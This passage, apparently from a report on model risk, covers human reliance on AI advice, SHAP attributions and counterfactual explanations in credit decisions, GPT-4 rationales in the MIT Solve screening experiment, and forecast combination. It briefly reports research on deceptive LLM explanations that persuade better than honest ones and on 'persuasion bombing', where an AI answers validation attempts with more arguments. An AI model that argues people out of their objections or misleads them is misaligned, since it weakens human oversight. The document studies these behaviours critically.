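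The researchers gave different groups different information about the AI. The table shows how often each group followed its recommendation.

| What participants learned about the AI | Steady demand | Volatile demand |
|---|---|---|
| General information only (black box) | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% |
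| Its total profit so far, beside their own | 41.2% | 54.8% |

Across the two versions, people who learned both why and how the AI made its recommendations followed them about nine percentage points less often than the black-box group, a gap too large to attribute to chance. For those who learned only how the AI calculated them, the gap was about seven points, which is less certain. The researchers suggest that seeing the calculation made people believe they could work out a better order themselves, which they call "computational overconfidence". This closely resembles the troubleshooting at Tapestry. However, information overload may also have contributed, because the group with the most to read followed the AI least when demand was volatile.

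The participants were mostly wrong to think they could do better than the AI. Only 52 of the 609 earned more than it did, and following it throughout would have raised average profits by about 3% when demand was steady and 27% when demand was volatile.

People who faced volatile demand followed the AI more than people who faced steady demand, but trusted it less. Their average trust rating after the task was 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the steady-demand group. They probably followed the AI because they had little idea what to order themselves. A risk team that counted only accepted recommendations would have concluded that they trusted it more.

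Participants who saw the AI's running profit beside their own trusted it more. They also followed it most often, but the difference from the black-box group was only about three points and could easily be chance. The researchers recruited this group in September 2022, four months after the others, which slightly weakens the comparison. The group's trust was based on the right sort of evidence, since a worse AI would have shown a lower profit, but nobody tested whether a lower profit would have reduced that trust.

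Evidence about real errors may be more useful than evidence about successes. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports that managers placed better inventory orders when they learned that their algorithm had performed well or badly, and that learning about bad performance helped more. They followed the recommendations more and thought harder about their orders. The benefit was greatest for weaker managers and for products with low or uncertain sales.

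This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people abandoned a model after seeing it err. But a manager placing orders can apply what she learns about the algorithm's weaknesses one product at a time. If that explains the difference, a risk team has less reason to worry about publishing a model's failures when managers can still override it.

### When an interpretable model is worth its cost

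The evidence so far concerns what people do when they see how a model works. But the main argument for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions is that people can find out whether a model is wrong or unfair before it does harm.

One published example uses three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check that the court has his age and record right, and his lawyer can object to a rule that treats young men differently from young women. If an opaque model had given the same answer, the lawyer would not know which fact to check. A post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the most influential inputs or a paragraph from a language model, could help only if it matched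 what the opaque model computed.

Advocates of interpretable models add that these models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones. With tables of meaningful facts, such as income, debts and missed payments, simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well once an analyst has prepared the data carefully. Complex methods have a much larger advantage with images. Tapestry's two models performed similarly, which fits the argument about tabular data.

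However, choosing an interpretable model does sometimes reduce profit. In a price-promotion experiment at a durable-goods retailer, the best policy simple enough to explain to customers earned 23 cents (7.5%) less profit per customer than the best black-box policy. The best simple policy came directly from the data rather than from simplifying the black-box policy, so a company that wants an explainable model should build one from the start.

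For a retailer with a million customers, 23 cents each adds up to $230,000. That may be too much to pay to be able to explain who received a discount, since few customers will ask, but a lender that has to tell people why it refused them credit might gladly pay it. The 7.5% comes from one retailer and one kind of decision, so a risk team should measure the cost for its own task by building both kinds of model and comparing them on cases it didn't use to build either.

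A team can still test an opaque model. If it can run the model whenever it likes, it can change one fact at a time, for example by doubling a supplier's debt to check that the estimated risk rises. It can also compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened. Tapestry could do this every week, because each week's sales provide new results. Opacity is a tolerable drawback in a model with a record like that.

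A model of rare, severe losses has no such record, so its reasoning is most of the evidence. The team needs to see which assumptions produce the loss and ask whether each is believable. This is even more important when the people who built the model benefit from a particular answer, as they did at JPMorgan, where the traders' side built a new model that halved value at risk.

The people who validate a model don't have to see the same information as those who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator, a data scientist looking for faults and a manager making a decision need different things from a model. A risk team can choose an interpretable model so that its own specialists can examine the formula line by line, and give the purchasing director a simpler page. That page would show the estimate, how the model's record on similar suppliers compares with her own, and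 a warning if this supplier is unlike the rest. She should still be able to see the formula if she asks, since she may know that one of its inputs is wrong. If she then wants to overrule the estimate, the team can ask her which input is wrong and how someone else could check it.

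## Explaining one credit decision with feature attributions

To show that an input is wrong, a manager first has to know which inputs moved the estimate. With an interpretable model, she can read this from the formula. With an opaque model, she usually gets a post-hoc explanation, most often a feature attribution, which divides one output among the model's inputs (its "features").

Suppose a small building firm applies for a loan. The bank's model gives it a 12% probability of default, compared with 4% for the average borrower, and the bank normally lends only when that probability is below 5%. The lender handling the application has financed building firms for twenty years and thinks this one is safe. In this simplified example, the model uses only two inputs, the firm's sector and its debt ratio (its debts as a share of its assets), which is 80%.

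### Dividing the eight points

To find out where the extra 8 percentage points come from, software runs the model with and without each input:

- With neither input, the estimate is 4%.
- With the debt ratio alone, it is 7%.
- With the sector alone, it is 6%.
- With both, it is 12%.

The debt ratio adds 3 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the sector. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages the contributions over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players.

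| Order | Debt ratio adds | Sector adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 7 − 4 = 3 | 12 − 7 = 5 |
| Sector first | 12 − 6 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½(3 + 6) = 4.5 | ½(5 + 2) = 3.5 |

The two values add up to the 8-point gap. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the estimate using only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each share is ½. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so software usually uses a sample of them.

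*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most common software for feature attribution. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing input must have a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

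The model can't run without a debt ratio, so the software substitutes other borrowers' ratios one at a time and averages the resulting estimates. The 6% for "sector alone" is the average estimate for a building firm with other borrowers' debt ratios.

The contributions depend on which borrowers the firm is compared with. If the bank compares it only with other builders, and their debts resemble everyone else's, the starting point is 6%. The sector then contributes nothing and the debt ratio contributes all 6 remaining points. Both charts are correct, but the first explains why the firm looks riskier than the average borrower, and the second why it looks riskier than the average builder. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, contributions that add up exactly do not show that the comparison was appropriate.

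*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) favours comparing a refused loan applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant wants to know where they fell short. The paper examines a procedure by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, whose published illustration used a much stronger profile for comparison, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

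### The interaction that the chart leaves out

On their own, the debt ratio adds 3 points and the sector adds 2, which makes 5. The remaining 3 points appear only when the model has both facts:

12 − 7 − 6 + 4 = 3.

This is an interaction. Perhaps builders wait a long time for their customers to pay, which makes heavy debts harder for them to carry. The Shapley calculation gives half of the interaction to each input, so the debt ratio gets 4.5 (3 + 1.5) and the sector gets 3.5 (2 + 1.5). The lender sees only a bar for each total and can't tell that either includes a share of the interaction.

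A different model could produce the same bars without any interaction. If it gave 8.5% with the debt ratio alone, 7.5% with the sector alone and 12% with both, the values would again be 4.5 and 3.5. But if the firm's debt ratio were a typing error and the true figure were unremarkable, correcting it would lower the estimate to about 6% under the first model and about 7.5% under the second. A lender who subtracts the 4.5-point bar from 12% gets 7.5%, which is wrong for her bank because it uses the first model.

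With more inputs, splitting an interaction can leave the most useful fact out of a notice to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four problems in an applicant's record. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving the four problems 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 points, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either problem in the notice. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

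Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a model adds a single penalty when either of two facts is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute none of the penalty to either fact.

### What would bring the estimate below 5%

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes these explanations to help people understand, contest or alter automated decisions.

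For the building firm, the software keeps the sector fixed and lowers the debt ratio until the estimate drops below 5%. The ratio has to fall below the typical level, which would still leave a builder at about 6%. Suppose the estimate reaches 4.9% when the firm's debts are 35% of its assets instead of 80%. This shows the lender how large a change is needed, which the bars did not. It also includes the whole interaction, because the software ran the model again.

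A counterfactual explanation is only guaranteed to hold for the exact case it describes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34. She has assumed that the advice still holds now that she is two years older, and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, but both assumptions can be wrong if the bank's model is complex.

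They propose that the provider of an explanation state the range over which it holds. In one of their examples, based on German credit data, an applicant with no savings would get the loan if he saved 100 marks. Saving more would also work, but the advice holds only if he does not open a current account. Few applicants would guess that condition, and one who opened an account to look more respectable might lose the loan.

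### Testing the lender's objection

The lender can now check whether the debt ratio and the sector are right. A misplaced decimal point or outdated accounts would be a good reason to reject the 12%. She can also look for a relevant fact that the model lacks.

Suppose she knows that the firm's owner lent it money equal to 25% of its assets and has signed an agreement to be repaid only after the bank. This is private information that a colleague can verify. Without the owner's loan, the debt ratio is 55% and the model's estimate is 7%. This information may therefore account for 5 of the 8 points, but the estimate is still above the bank's limit. She would need another reason to call the firm as safe as the average borrower.

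Even this test can mislead if other firms' debt ratios also include loans from their owners. The model would have learned from borrowers whose debts look worse than they are, so removing the loan for this firm alone would make the firm look too safe. The risk team should find out how the bank recorded such loans in the model's training data before accepting the 7%.

A two-bar chart gives the lender something to dispute, as the simple formula did for Tapestry's allocators. Asking her for a document and a new run of the model makes it harder for her to explain the figure away.

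### A tidy chart from a bad model

Neither explanation shows that 12% is the right figure, because the Shapley formula uses only the model's outputs and not borrowers' actual repayments.

Suppose an analyst mixed up two sector codes while preparing the data, so the model learned how often restaurants default and applied that to builders. Builders with debts like this firm's actually default 3% of the time. The model still gives 4%, 7%, 6% and 12%, so the chart still shows 4.5 and 3.5, which add up to 8. The lender is right in this case, but she sees the same chart she would see if she were wrong. The contributions would still sum exactly even if someone chose the four outputs at random.

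Lundberg and Lee call their first condition "local accuracy", a term that can mislead readers. It means that the contributions match the model's output for this borrower, which they can do perfectly even when the forecast is useless.

The chart might still help uncover the mistake. A lender surprised by the sector's 3.5 points could ask how often builders default, and the risk team could look it up. But people tend to query only the bars that surprise them. If the analyst's mistake had inflated the effect of debt instead, the chart would have looked sensible, because lenders expect debt to matter. The risk team can find out whether the model is accurate only by comparing its past estimates with actual defaults.

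SHAP values can explain a model's output without showing whether its probabilities are accurate. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined several machine-learning methods into one model, tested it on 32,581 consumer loan applications and explained its outputs with SHAP. The model ranked borrowers very well, giving a borrower who defaulted a higher risk than one who repaid about 95% of the time. But its probabilities missed the observed default rates by roughly 12 percentage points on average, more than twice the error the researchers had decided to allow. An error that large could make a 12% estimate meaningless, and the SHAP values would not reveal it.

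The same test shows why an attribution does not identify a cause. A previous default was one of the strongest predictors in a simple model of these loans, but it ranked 16th of 17 inputs in the complex one. The complex model relied on the lender's internal loan grade, which already reflected previous defaults. An explanation that left out past defaults would describe the model accurately, but an applicant might wrongly conclude that those defaults had not hurt the application.

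The building firm's debt ratio may be high because its customers pay late, and those late payments may also lead to default. The owner could lower the ratio by selling the firm's cranes and repaying part of the debt. The estimated risk of default would fall, but the firm might be less able to finish its contracts and more likely to default.

The lender also cannot safely apply one borrower's explanation to the next. Pratama and Tseng explained 100 applications, and income pushed the estimate in one direction for 53% of them and in the other direction for the rest. Some of this variation is sensible, because the effect of income on risk depends on the size of the loan.

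US law on refused credit also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A lender that turns down a consumer must state the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues note that these must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender with a bad model could meet this duty by describing those factors accurately. The duty still applies, although the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025.

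### When explanations disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output. For the building firm, one method might measure how far the estimate falls when it removes one input from the full model, which gives 6 points for the debt ratio and 5 for the sector. Another might measure how much each input adds on its own, which gives 3 and 2. Both results differ from the Shapley values of 4.5 and 3.5, but all three sets of numbers are true of the same model.

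In this example the debt ratio always ranks first, but with more inputs the ranking can change too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs than on criminal-justice data with 7, and at least as strong for a neural network as for a simpler model.

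When practitioners saw conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses indicated either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to choose. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted towards approval. The interviewee would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, although it was the same prediction and equally likely to be right in both cases.

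More recent tests on credit data show the same problem. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for slightly altered versions of the case. In Pratama and Tseng's test, the two methods shared 8 of their 10 most important inputs but agreed only weakly on the order, and LIME's top input came 11th under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that on German credit data, LIME and the SHAP methods shared only 6 of their top ten inputs. The way a bank records a fact can also change the attributions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that sorting a number such as age into bands can make it look more or less important.

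Even a single method can explain the same decision differently each time it is run, because the software draws a random sample of comparison borrowers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model confidently predicted bad credit. SHAP first attributed the prediction mainly to the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model and borrower ranked savings, current account status and credit history highest.

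That example is unusual for its dataset, where the leading input kept first place in about 96% of runs. But on a larger credit dataset, with the same type of neural network and 100 comparison borrowers, the leading input differed between two runs 43% of the time. A single run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per borrower. A bank may not want to repeat the runs for every customer, but 20 runs for one disputed loan would take a few minutes.

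Replacing the comparison borrowers with a few typical profiles made the runs agree much more closely. However, the top inputs often differed from those Hwang and colleagues got with the full data, so a stable explanation may not be the one the bank wanted.

Retraining the model can change the explanation too, especially when two inputs carry nearly the same information. One version may rely on salary and another on bonus, yet predict equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. In their simulation of a lender with five related income inputs, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 versions of the model the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, a change that would make little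 difference to most applicants.

Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in a set of 32,581 real loans, because the related inputs differed clearly in importance. These appear to be the same loans that Pratama and Tseng used. If so, the order one explanation method gives can stay the same after retraining and still differ from the order another method gives, although the two teams also used different models.

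Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 versions of a model on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The credit limit was the most important input in 96 versions, but one mid-ranked input had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. They measured importance across all accounts, which usually varies less than importance for a single customer.

Averaging the attributions from many versions gives a steadier ranking, and in the simulated lender the main reason no longer changed. But the average describes the whole group of models, so a bank that uses only one of them would be explaining its decision partly with models it didn't use. It can avoid this by averaging the models' estimates as well, or by reporting related inputs together, for example as "income" rather than salary and bonus. The building firm's two inputs are too different to combine, and their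 bars are only one point apart. Before the risk team tells the lender that debt was the main reason for the 12%, it should check that the debt ratio still ranks first with other comparison borrowers and after retraining.

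## Innovation screening: written explanations from a language model

A feature attribution, whatever its faults, is calculated by running the model it explains, but a language model can write a few sentences about why a case looks risky without any such calculation. In a field experiment at MIT Solve, sentences like these made people less likely to correct the AI when it was wrong.

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups working on social problems. It had more than 2,200 applicants in 2024, and its staff usually reject about half in a first screening. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could help with this step. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 applications and collected 3,002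 decisions.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the set-up. Seventy-two of the evaluators were Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the rest were students or recent graduates. Each evaluator was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: the application alone, the application with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject it, or the application with the recommendation and a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application.

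An application had to meet all five criteria to pass. Three were factual, such as whether the start-up had at least a prototype. The other two called for opinion, including whether the application was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 separately estimated the probability that the application met each criterion. The researchers set the passing score at 75% for each, which produced 20 recommendations to pass and 28 to reject.

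The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. Evaluators without AI did not see the recommendation, so their figures show how often decisions matched without its influence.

| Applications | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 advised rejection | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4 advised passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |

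Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. The rationale added about five points of agreement on rejections and none on passes. Judging from the figures, evaluators without AI rejected about 31% of the applications, while Solve wanted to remove more than half. A push towards rejection was therefore partly what Solve needed.

The researchers judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with experts' ratings of the same applications. The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version's conclusion that recommendations alone improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not". Whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI therefore seems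 to depend on the analysis, but neither version found that adding the rationale helped.

According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology firm Okoone's summary of the research, the rationale reduced wrong acceptances, in which an evaluator passes an application that the experts would reject. But it substantially increased wrong rejections, in which an evaluator turns down an application that the experts would advance.

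When GPT-4 advised rejecting an application that the experts rated highly, evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time. Those who also saw the rationale overrode it about 40% of the time. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives these figures in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from his business school.

This drop probably comes from very few applications. Across all 28 rejections, overrides fell by only about five percentage points, from 40% to 35%. If the rationale made no difference to the correct rejections, a 40-point fall on the wrong ones would produce that overall fall only if about one rejection in eight was wrong, which is three or four applications. About 21 people judged each application in each condition, so one careless evaluator is unlikely to explain the drop, but something peculiar to those few applications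 could.

### Why the rationale worked mainly on rejections

The asymmetry may arise partly because evaluators who saw only the recommendation already agreed with 88% of the passes, so a rationale could raise agreement by at most 12 points. On rejections, it removed about an eighth of the disagreement (5 points out of 40). The same proportional reduction on passes would be 1.5 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

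According to Okoone, the researchers' own explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejection also feels safer when the facts are uncertain, because it commits no money and leaves things as they are.

The screening rules probably strengthened this effect. Evaluators who rejected an application had to name the criterion it failed, and a rationale for rejection gave them one. A rationale for passing could offer only reassurance that the application failed none of the five criteria, which gave them nothing specific to act on.

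The rationale also had more influence where evaluators could not check it. In the earlier analysis, it raised agreement by 12 percentage points when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion, such as whether the idea was "good enough". It made no significant difference when the rejection concerned a matter of fact, such as a missing prototype, which evaluators could check in the application.

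Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and when GPT-4's comments on different criteria were consistent. Consistency is weak evidence that the comments are correct, because if GPT-4 is wrong about what a start-up does, it may repeat the error under several criteria, making one mistake look like several separate problems with the start-up.

Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and non-experts, so expertise offered little protection. Medicine may be different. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in research on skin cancer diagnosis, clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch the AI's errors. Clinicians often learn what a suspicious mole turned out to be, which gives them the feedback that skilled intuition needs, while screeners seldom hear what became of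 the start-ups they rejected.

### Predicting incomes and exam results

The experts' ratings in the Solve experiment are also opinions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. The 320 participants were recruited online and divided into eight groups of 40. Half read a few facts about a person, such as age and education, and judged whether that person earned more than a certain amount. The others judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a class.

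Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Its predictions were right about 68% of the time for students and 72% to 76% of the time for incomes. Some groups saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right.

Explanations did not detectably change accuracy. Their presence and style accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in accuracy after allowing for the task, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). They accounted for 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI, a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.03).

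The neutral explanation had the clearest effect on reliance. The persuasive one had a weaker effect, and the extreme one's effect seemed weaker still, although the researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would produce more reliance. Keeping generated text neutral therefore does not solve the problem for a risk team, because neutral text can still affect reliance.

If people follow a fairly good AI more often, their accuracy should normally rise. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by

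0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2 points.

If reliance on correct predictions rose by five points, reliance on wrong ones would have to rise by nearly 12 points for accuracy to stay the same. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. This suggests that explanations did not help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but the experiment may have been too small to rule out a two-point gain in accuracy.

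### What produces the rationale

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. It writes its reasons the same way, so they can be fluent and relevant without describing how it reached its answer.

The student prompt told GPT-4o to give its prediction before its explanation, so the written reasons could not have influenced the prediction. The researchers varied the explanation style by changing the prompt's final instruction, so how persuasive the text sounded depended on that instruction and not on the strength of the evidence. The prediction stayed the same across styles for 56 of 58 people in the income task and 55 of 58 students.

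At MIT Solve, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before its probability, so the reasoning could influence the probability. Lane and colleagues write that the reasoning was still "not a trace of actual decision-making", and note that another run on the same application could produce different reasons and a different probability.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what determined the output. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) sets out a simple test. When a language model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, the tester supplies the fact and asks again.

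In the paper's example, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to identify which of two named films had the director who died later. It received short profiles of six films and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. That reason sounds sensible, but the film was not one of the two in the question, so it would have been the wrong answer even if its profile had included the date.

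A reason can also be false when the recommendation is right. MIT Solve later built a screening tool for its own staff, and its article *Did AI Get It Right?* reports how the tool performed. Staff agreed with 70 of the 80 decisions they audited. But among the applications that both staff and the tool had rejected, staff judged at least one of the tool's selected reasons incorrect in 53% of cases. They were happier with its longer written rationales, and considered 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

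A false reason therefore gives a reviewer good cause to look at the recommendation again, but does not show that it is wrong. Reviewers also cannot assume that false explanations will sound less convincing than true ones. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*).

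### Explanations that are easier to check

Some researchers reply that explanations fail when checking them is too much work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading test in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as doing the test unaided, so people accepted the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues tested this idea in five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people's over-reliance on the AI depended on the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and on the money at stake.

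The same article describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues in which explanations helped with one task and may have hurt with another. In the first experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. In the second, 100 people solved visual puzzles. Those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the AI's probability of being right corrected 37.5%.

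A reader can check an explanation of a logic question by rereading the question, but to check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, she has to turn the words back into shapes. This could explain the contrast, though the two experiments also used different AI models and styles of explanation. The puzzle groups had only 20 people each, and the differences between these groups in how many mistakes people corrected were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

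*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) offers better evidence for explanations. It studied advice from an AI that combines different kinds of input, and measured "appropriate reliance" (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice). Explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, with no measurable fall in how often they corrected wrong advice. So explanations don't always suppress useful overrides, but these did not help people detect errors either.

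Breaking the advice into parts, which might seem to make checking easier, did reduce the number of errors people corrected.

Showing uncertainty also has a mixed record. Probabilities seemed to help people catch errors in the visual puzzles, but in the logic test people who saw them got only 47.0% right, the lowest score of any group. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations of why an AI was uncertain. The researchers expected these to help people judge claims better than explanations of why the AI reached its verdict. Participants rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation, but the two did not differ in the expected ways. Some participants caught errors by comparing the explanations with the evidence, which suggests that the evidence should appear next to the explanations.

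MIT Solve's live tool passes or rejects the clearer applications and sends the doubtful ones to staff. MIT Solve states that the tool halved screening time in 2025, when more than 2,900 applications arrived, without lowering the quality of evaluation. Only 3% of the doubtful applications reached the semi-final, so the tool does not seem to have marked many of the best ones as doubtful.

A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated. The paper on the original Solve experiment describes GPT-4's confidence scores as learned patterns of expressing certainty, not true probabilities. If a risk team prints "85% confident" below an explanation without checking such scores against outcomes, the figure may only make the explanation more persuasive.

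The Solve researchers also suggest testing explanations that give reasons for and against accepting a proposal. A language model can usually write a good paragraph for either side, and seeing both would remind readers that a good paragraph is weak evidence. But two paragraphs of equal length can make a strong case and a weak one look equally convincing.

### When an executive stops objecting

Suppose the food company's risk team asks a language model to explain in writing the 30% chance that its packaging supplier will deliver late. The model's explanation is that the supplier's payment discipline has weakened and energy costs are squeezing its margins. The purchasing director objects that a software change delayed the invoices. The team puts her objection to the model, which replies that administrative delays often accompany financial strain. She can't think of an answer, so she hires the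 second supplier.

Her objection was about one input, and the reply would be the same whether or not she was right about it. To answer her, the team has to find out when the supplier changed its software, compare that date with the late invoices, and run the risk model again without those invoices. If the estimate falls to 12%, below the 20% at which the company hires a second supplier, her objection should change the decision. If it falls only to 27%, the recommendation stands even if she is right about the invoices.

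Asking a language model to defend its own text is a poor substitute for this work. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research on "persuasion bombing", in which professionals try to validate an AI's output and it responds with more arguments for accepting its answer. An executive who is short of time will probably run out of replies before the model does.

The risk team can record the executive's objection in her own words before anyone generates a response, then write beneath it the fact or new calculation that settled it. If there is nothing to write, the objection is still open, even if she has stopped raising it. The report can cite the invoice, contract or figure behind each claim about the supplier, so that she can check the claim faster than she could investigate the supplier herself.

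The team should take particular care with generated text that recommends rejection. The Solve researchers could count wrong rejections because experts had rated every application, including the ones that evaluators turned down. A company that drops a supplier or declines a project rarely learns how it would have performed, so it could keep making mistaken rejections on persuasive advice for years without seeing the effect in its results. The team could send a random sample of rejected cases to a reviewer who sees the documents but not the recommendation or its rationale. The size of the sample should depend on how much harm a wrong rejection does. A payment wrongly blocked by a fraud check may waste an hour of someone's time, while a wrongly rejected supplier may have been the cheapest available.

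## A worked example: testing a default model against a lending committee

Lending is a good setting to test these checks because a lender makes many similar decisions and eventually learns how its loans turned out. The lender and all the figures in this example are imaginary. The lender has 2,000 small-business loans and loses about $25,000 on each default. Its lending committee expects 2% of the loans to default over the next year, or 40 loans and a loss of $1 million. The risk team's new model predicts 5%, or 100 loans and a loss of $2.5 million.

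The committee members have lent to local firms for decades and think the model overestimates the risk of default. The risk team first defines a default as falling 90 days behind on payments within the next twelve months, so that the model's and the committee's figures measure the same thing.

### Weighing 2% against 5%

Splitting the difference would give 3.5%, but that makes sense only if the two forecasters are about equally accurate. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to decide how much weight it should get. They concluded that the combination can have a smaller mean squared error than either set alone. If neither side is biased, the best weight on the model is

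w = (h² − rhm) ÷ (h² + m² − 2rhm).

Here, h and m are the typical sizes of the committee's and the model's errors (strictly, the standard deviations), and r is the correlation between those errors. The correlation is 0 if the committee's errors have no linear relation to the model's, and 1 if both always err in the same direction and in the same proportion.

Suppose the committee typically misses by 2 percentage points and the model by 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. The weight on the model is then 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the combined estimate is

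0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%.

This estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 points, slightly better than the model's 1 point. A plain average would have a typical error of about 1.1 points, so giving the committee equal weight would be less accurate than using the model alone.

If r is 0.5 instead, the model's weight becomes (4 − 1) ÷ (4 + 1 − 2) = 1, and the committee's view adds nothing, even though the two still make different mistakes. With these numbers, whenever the model is 1 point too low, the committee is also 1 point too low on average (0.5 × 2 ÷ 1), and the rest of the committee's error is unrelated to the model's. The committee's figure is therefore the model's figure plus noise, and mixing it in would only make the estimate worse. This could happen if both rely on the same company accounts and the committee's other impressions are unreliable.

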